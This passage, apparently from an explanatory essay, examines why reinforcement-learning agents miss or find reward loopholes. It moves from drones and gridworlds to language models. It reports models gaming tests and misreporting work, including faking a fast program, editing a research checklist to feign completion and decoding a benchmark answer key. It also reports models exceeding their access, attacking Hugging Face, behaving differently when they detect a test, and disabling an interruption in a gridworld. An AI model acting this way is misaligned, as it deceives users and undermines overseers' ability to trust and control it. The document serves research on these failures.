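Even with the curriculum, the drones missed slightly faster flights. On three simple courses, an optimisation method calculated the fastest possible flights, which took 0.95 or 0.96 seconds. The learned policies took between 0.98 and 1.00 seconds. Penicka and colleagues attribute the gap to a trade-off between speed and safety, since the fastest routes almost touch the obstacles.

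For fixed-wing aircraft, Gong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *VVC-Gym*, report a more complete failure. Their task was to bring an aircraft to a chosen speed and direction. On the hard version, PPO struggled to learn any skill in 200 million steps unless it first imitated flights by a simple hand-designed controller. Because the agent lost up to 1 point per step until it reached its target, Gong and colleagues also had to stop it from ending episodes early on purpose. One of their remedies was a penalty for failing with n steps left of

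−(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

which is the most the agent could have lost by flying on.

### Reward reinforces what the agent has tried

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* offers a general explanation of why training can miss a strategy that would yield more reward. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because a reward changes the agent by strengthening whatever computations led up to it. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an agent each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The agent's network is probably representing rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens behaviour directed at rubbish and bins. Seizing the button might yield far more reward, but training can't strengthen that behaviour if the agent has never done anything like it.

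The policy-gradient formula supports the narrower point about untried actions. In a standard policy network, which turns a score for each action into a probability, training changes the score of action a on average in proportion to

π(a) × [Q(a) − V]

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes the action, Q(a) the return that follows, and V the average return from that situation. Suppose that an honest action has a probability of one half and a return of 2, that the average is 1, and that a loophole has a return of 100 but a probability of one in a million. The push towards the honest action is 0.5. The push towards the loophole is about 0.0001, and nearly all of it comes from rare episodes that a real run may never include. Lyu and colleagues' language-model experiment fits this formula, since the first loophole to take hold was always the one with the highest product of frequency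 and acceptance.

Turner later said that the essay addresses "model-free policy gradient algorithms like PPO and REINFORCE", as quoted in a reply to the LessWrong discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*. According to that reply, the argument does not cover people, who plan with a model of the world at least some of the time, or other capable agents. An agent with such a model can predict that an action will earn reward before trying it, if the model is right about that action.

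Another objection is that, although training can reinforce only what the agent tries, better exploration keeps widening that range. For example, one agent found the NetHack Oracle exploit that earlier methods had missed. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of reward hacks, because a more capable search may find some that earlier ones did not. Turner can still be right about what one training run can reinforce, since this objection is about what future runs will try.

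How fast the range widens depends on the kind of improvement. If an agent searches blindly, a thousand times as many episodes let it open a two-action lock that is only ten steps longer. With the 18 actions of an Atari joystick, the same increase adds between two and three steps. A better starting policy can widen the range far more. An agent that picks the right action at each step with 80 percent probability, instead of 50 percent, opens the 20-step lock about once in 87 episodes.

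But a starting policy favors some actions over others, which can make a strategy harder to find as well as easier. An agent that picks the right action only 20 percent of the time would open the lock about once in 10¹⁴ episodes. Imitating people helps agents explore what people do, but some loopholes involve things people don't do. The early-game Minecraft videos seem to have kept the agent away from ghost crafting for this reason.

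### Counting the misses

Catalogues of reward hacking don't show how often agents miss loopholes, since they record only the ones that agents found. Dharna and colleagues also chose their cases for being surprising and mostly left out staged tests. A miss is harder to record than a success, because somebody has to know about the loophole that the agent failed to find. For example, researchers learned that earlier methods had missed the NetHack loophole only after a later agent found it.

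Researchers can avoid this problem by building the loophole into the environment themselves. For *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small grid environments with two scores: a reward that the agent receives and a hidden measure of what the designers want. In one environment, the agent has to cross a square on the way to its goal that has a 50 percent chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. It can take a detour to press a button that turns off this interruption. The agent loses a few points by taking the detour, but if it is interrupted, it misses the 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every remaining step.

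Leike and colleagues tested two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden measure. In the environments where the two scores agreed, both had trouble reaching the highest return. So algorithms that exploited a simple flaw in one task could still miss the best strategy in another.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* describes a robot that can either carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The robot receives a reward for every square that does not look dirty to a sensor, so both methods earn the same reward. Hiding dirt takes one action once the robot has reached it, while delivering it to the bin takes four stages. After 500 episodes, a DQN agent hid dirt twice and delivered none.

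The trained agent found the loophole of hiding dirt, but a hand-written policy that hid all four patches scored higher. When the researcher penalised hiding dirt and leaving it undelivered, cleaning properly became the better strategy, but the agent still needed demonstrations to learn it. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the stored demonstrations, and the agent stopped cleaning properly. The experiment used only one layout, so it shows a preference for short routes but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

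In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a planted loophole took hold in 12 of 36 runs. The best-known count comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They hand-built nine flawed rewards across four simulated settings. For most of these, they trained networks of very different sizes on the flawed reward and measured the true reward.

| Setting | Flaw in the reward | Did larger networks do worse on the true reward? | Was the change sudden? |
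|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
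| Atari Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Medical risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The researchers designed every flaw, so five out of nine is not the rate at which ordinary rewards go wrong. The count also depends on what they varied. When the reward in the Riverraid game put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

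One of the cases marked "No" also contains a loophole that some agents missed. With the penalty for shooting, agents earned reward by keeping their plane alive while firing as little as possible. Some found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, which kept it safe without firing and earned a high reward. Others learned to steer past the enemies instead, although the same bug was available to them.

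### Capability thresholds

Pan and colleagues call the sudden changes in the table phase transitions. In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size learned to stop their own cars on the slip road. This let the many cars on the motorway speed up, which raised the average despite the stopped cars. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of this strategy.

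Pan and colleagues acknowledge that network size is only a rough measure of ability, and they tried other measures. When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the flawed reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. None of their measures directly measures how widely an agent explores, so the thresholds do not show whether small networks never tried the higher-reward strategy or could not carry it out.

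Later work found that some skills appear only after an agent has had enough imitation training before reinforcement learning begins. In the Minecraft project, models made crafting tables only if they had imitated more than 5,000 hours of video. After further training on house-building, only models that had started with the full 70,000 hours made stone tools. An agent cannot be rewarded for a step it never takes, so a small gain in early skill can suddenly give it access to a chain of later rewards.

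An agent can also stop using a reward hack as it becomes more capable. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent abandons ghost crafting once it can reliably earn the larger rewards that require a real table. As an agent gets better at finding high-reward strategies, it should drop the loopholes that earn little and keep or discover those that earn a lot.

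## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning find such strategies more easily?

Most agents in the earlier sections started with random behaviour and had to find a loophole by chance before training could reinforce it. A language model has already learned to predict text from much of the internet, including program code, discussions of how people cheat on tests, and articles about reward hacking. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can mark automatically. The model is the policy, its actions are pieces of text or commands to a computer, and the reward is usually a score for the finished work. Researchers call models that learn to write out their reasoning before they answer "reasoning models".

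### Thinking of a whole plan at once

An agent that explores at random needs a separate piece of luck for every step of an exploit. A model that knows the trick needs to think of it only once, because the later steps follow from the plan. Suppose a model thinks of a 20-step exploit in one attempt out of 100 and then gets each step right 95 percent of the time. Its chance of success is

0.01 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.0036

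or about one in 280. Random choices open a 20-step combination lock about once in a million attempts.

Unlike a random explorer, a language model can also learn from an attempt that gets no reward. It can consider why its score was low and what the scoring program might accept instead.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) measured how much more often OpenAI models of that year found such strategies when they could reflect on a failed attempt and try again. In one task, the model had a checklist of research work that it could no longer finish. It could earn a high reward only by editing the checklist to make the user think it had done the work. In 10,000 separate attempts, the small model GPT-4o-mini never did this. The researchers then showed each model its reward after a failed attempt, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again with everything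 so far still in its context. With these retries, GPT-4o-mini edited the checklist in 2 percent of runs, and the highest rate for any model was 97 percent.

Extra attempts alone don't explain the difference. A model that never succeeds in 10,000 attempts very probably has a true success rate below 0.03 percent, so even ten more independent attempts would succeed in no more than about 0.3 percent of runs. But the low score was an unusually strong clue in this task, because honest work could never score well. On a harder task, where the model had to edit the program that calculated its own reward, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini succeeded through reflection alone.

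### Training still needs an example

Reflection of this kind does not change the model's parameters. Training can make the behaviour permanent, but only once the model has tried it. McKee-Reid and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on its own highest-scoring attempts at a series of increasingly dishonest tasks. Without reflection, two of the three training runs stopped early because the model had too few successes to learn from, and it never edited its reward program. With reflection, it did so in two of three runs, though very rarely. Three runs of each kind are not many, but the result is consistent with reasoning supplying the rare successes that training needs.

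Language models can find some loopholes without reasoning. Dharna and colleagues recount how a team at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model for too long on a reward for positive sentiment, and the model learned to turn every story into a wedding party. Slightly happier endings presumably scored slightly higher from the start, so the model could learn this strategy without first identifying the flaw in the reward.

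*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a similar problem at OpenAI in 2026. The overview comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. OpenAI had built a reward to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, but the reward happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models mentioned them more often, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train other models, which strengthened the habit. Both loopholes took one step to exploit, and the models found them during training without anyone pointing them out.

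### Longer exploits in training

Knowledge matters more when the loophole is in the computer system around the task. Rogero reports that the Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's language models, blocked certain actions on GitHub, a website that stores much of the world's program code, because coding agents were using the site to cheat. The agents then tried other commands. A language model that knows what it is looking for can try a substitute immediately, without exploring at random again.

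A habit learned in one environment can also carry over to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that some training environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials while it operated a computer. Related reward hacking then appeared in environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. The company checked every environment of this type and removed the faulty ones from later runs. Guessing a password takes few steps, but the model did not have to rediscover the idea in each environment.

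Rogero describes the longest exploit on record, in which OpenAI models used an internal OpenAI software-management system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to each other and later with administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Shortly afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned. OpenAI describes the attack as an incident during model evaluation, so discovering exploits in training overlapped with using them outside it.

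This sequence had many steps, several of which depended on earlier ones, so it is strong evidence that language-model agents can carry out long unintended strategies. However, training may not have had to pass credit back along the whole sequence, because exchanging messages could have raised the models' scores long before they had administrator control. The hide-and-seek seekers similarly learned box surfing from skills that were already useful separately.

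Rogero describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave the reasoning model o3 new beliefs about what its users, its developers and the grading program each preferred. When these preferences conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader's, and more so as training progressed. A model with this tendency could look for a loophole in an environment where no loophole had ever earned it reward. Turner's narrower point would still hold, since something earlier in training must have reinforced the tendency.

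### When researchers supply the hacks

In Anthropic's best-known experiment on reward hacking, described in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about the hacks before reinforcement learning. They either trained it on documents written to describe the hacks or put the information in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, and it learned to use the hacks.

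Rogero reports that, outside those tasks, the model also deceived, disrupted monitors and sabotaged safety research much more often. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better. Researchers do not fully understand why this helps, and later work has found gaps in the remedy.

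The experiment gives good evidence about what happens once a model has learned to hack, but it can't show how often a model would think of such tricks without help, or how long it would take. The documents described tricks that the model would otherwise have had to find by exploring. Lyu and colleagues gave similar help when they planted loopholes in a small model's answers. Supplying the tricks was not unrealistic, because a model may learn of similar ones from the internet. The experiment also doesn't test long planning, because the model already had a description of what to do.

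### Cheating after training has ended

Many of the most quoted cases come from tests of finished models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests in which METR, a nonprofit evaluator, gave OpenAI's o3 and other models tasks in software development and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and stopped the scorer from measuring the real running time, so the program appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

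METR does not feed its scores back into the model as reward, so the cheating is evidence of what o3 had learned earlier or could work out during the task. In a task with programming-contest questions, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from files that did not contain them. This suggests an earlier habit, and METR counted it as reward hacking because training may have instilled the behaviour.

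On HCAST, METR's broad collection of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, or in about 30 percent of runs, and on one of these tasks it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that this was partly because o3 had access to the whole scoring program in RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that access. Even the lower rate matters for training, because 1,000 attempts will contain about seven examples of cheating for reward to reinforce.

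Unlike the CoastRunners boat, o3 could answer questions about what its users wanted. After it had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. These answers do not show whether the model meant to deceive anyone. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute likewise uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent.

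METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat. On one task, o3 described a plan to reward hack in 16 of 20 attempts with the original instructions, 14 of 20 when asked not to reward hack, and 19 of 20 when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance. The human experts who did METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

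### Eight ways to game a task

METR focused on o3 and software tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) made a broader comparison in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something its developers or users would not want, and tested finished models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in them. The last column gives a rough count of the steps that depend on one another.

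| Setting | How the model can game it | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Leave out a feedback link more often when the customer is hostile | 1 |
| Data entry | Invent an answer to a task whose instructions are missing | 2 or 3 |
| Email assistant | Tell the user to ignore an email that recommends a rival assistant | 1 |
| Sales | Record an invalid sale to reach a quota | 1 or more |
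| Programming, easy problems | Write code that passes every test, including one that is wrong | 1 to 3 tries |
| Programming, hard problems | The same | 1 to 3 tries |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Pick a wrong answer after being told it will score highly | 1 |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Pick a harmful action that earns high reward | 1 |

Every frontier model gamed some runs in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, least often. In one data-entry run, Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the grading program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary in that format.

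The customer-service and email rates each measure the difference between a model's behaviour in two situations, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count a negative difference as zero. Random variation can therefore produce a small positive rate even if the model treats both situations alike.

#### The effect of reinforcement learning

To see what reinforcement learning contributes, the study compared four pairs of models with public parameters. The second model in each pair was made by training the first further: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3. In all four pairs, the second model gamed its task more often, with relative increases ranging from 32 percent for OLMo to 170 percent.

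The OLMo comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning least well, because the first OLMo model had already learned to imitate the answers of reasoning models, and its later training combined reinforcement learning with a method that uses preferences between answers. Among the other comparisons, the smallest increase was 56 percent, for DeepSeek.

Averaged over the models, the rate rose in all but one of the settings, by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. All these models had trained on coding problems, where they may have learned similar tricks. They may also have become more capable. Some of the earlier models had trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, so they had little opportunity to cheat.

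Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not see the frontier models' training environments, and say they cannot distinguish habits reinforced by reward from a general style of reasoning. Their results are good evidence that reinforcement learning makes exploitation more common when models are in use, but they don't show that the models discovered these particular loopholes during training.

#### The effect of thinking longer

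If models find loopholes by reasoning, more reasoning should help them find more. The study tested this on six models with adjustable effort. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant about 2,500 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), and high effort meant 16,000. All six gamed their tasks more often at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three. Every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced the gaming. The two Claude models gamed their tasks at least as often with no reasoning as at any other level.

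This is weak support for the idea that reasoning replaces exploration, but the tasks were poorly suited to testing it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately chose exploits that weaker models could carry out. In the multiple-choice tasks, the model was given the answer that would score highly, so it had little left to discover by reasoning longer. The researchers did not include long programming or computer-use tasks, where longer reasoning might matter more.

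#### Offering a way out

In three settings where the model could not do the whole task honestly, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried giving it a way out. They told it to skip a data-entry task it could not solve, or to use a "bailout" command in the programming settings. With this option, invented data-entry answers fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, which still gave them 7 percent of the time. The option worked less well for programming. Across all three settings, it greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but made no difference or slightly increased it for the rest.

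They also told models directly not to use the exploit in question. This lowered the overall rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. The rate dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but changed less in the programming settings. METR's requests had been more general, which may be one reason they had so little effect on o3. A designer can forbid a particular exploit only after thinking of it, so such instructions offer less protection against unforeseen strategies.

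### The newest models

More capable models do not always cheat more. Rogero lists two comparisons in which they generally did and a third in which they cheated less. OpenAI's models were the exception in one of the first two, and Anthropic's in the other. Task difficulty may explain the mixed results. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, some models that did not cheat on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions. A stronger model can solve more tasks honestly, but it can also find ways to cheat that a weaker model would miss.

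Some of these strategies take several steps. In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, while looking for answers on the internet, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, searched for the answer key and decoded it. Rogero counts two successes and sixteen failures. A simpler shortcut, retrieving a known solution, was much more common. In June, the software company Cursor had another model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of programming problems, and the reviewer judged that Opus had retrieved the solution instead of working it out in 63 percent of the successful runs.

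Developers have reported progress since then. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheats in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. That rate depends on the environments as well as the model, because cheating is less likely to succeed in a well-built environment. In another post, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour.

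After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases, and the later GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement on one test of the models' behaviour in use. The test did not measure how often either model tried to exceed its scope during training.

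A low rate in a test may also depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a deliberately tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent).

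Over a larger set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5, the next best model, about 30 percent. But Fable 5.2 still exploited weak scoring in an ordinary programming task. The investigation took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They suggest that measured cheating may fall without an equal fall in the ability to find loopholes.

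### Long plans without physics or fatal mistakes

The next table compares the cases by when the model found or used the exploit and how many steps it took.

| Case | Training or use | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding parties and goblins | Training | 1 |
| Guessing login credentials | Training, then other environments | A few |
| OpenAI's internal system and Hugging Face | Both | Many, over more than two months |
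| Editing the research checklist | Use, after reflection | 2 or 3 |
| Faking a fast program | Use | At least 2, written as one program |
| Decoding a benchmark's answer key | Use | At least 3 |

These plans are short, except in OpenAI's incident. Their steps also differ from a NetHack player's or a pilot's, because a model can often write several steps at once, run the result and correct it.

None of the cases involves moving bodies, and none requires an action at an exact moment. Mistakes usually had minor consequences. Many of o3's attempts to cheat failed, and failure generally meant only a low score or another try. Even the crash of OpenAI's internal system did not end the training run. The cases therefore test planning, a few of them severely, but they hardly test physical control or risk management.

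Knowledge from text would help less with those two demands. A language model could probably work out the hard-deck lure from the rules of AlphaDogfight, without having seen it succeed. But an agent would still need practice in the simulator to fly precisely enough to carry it out. The language model might shorten that practice by rewarding promising early steps, as Llama 2 did for the NetHack agent, but the flying agent would still have to survive enough dives to learn from them.
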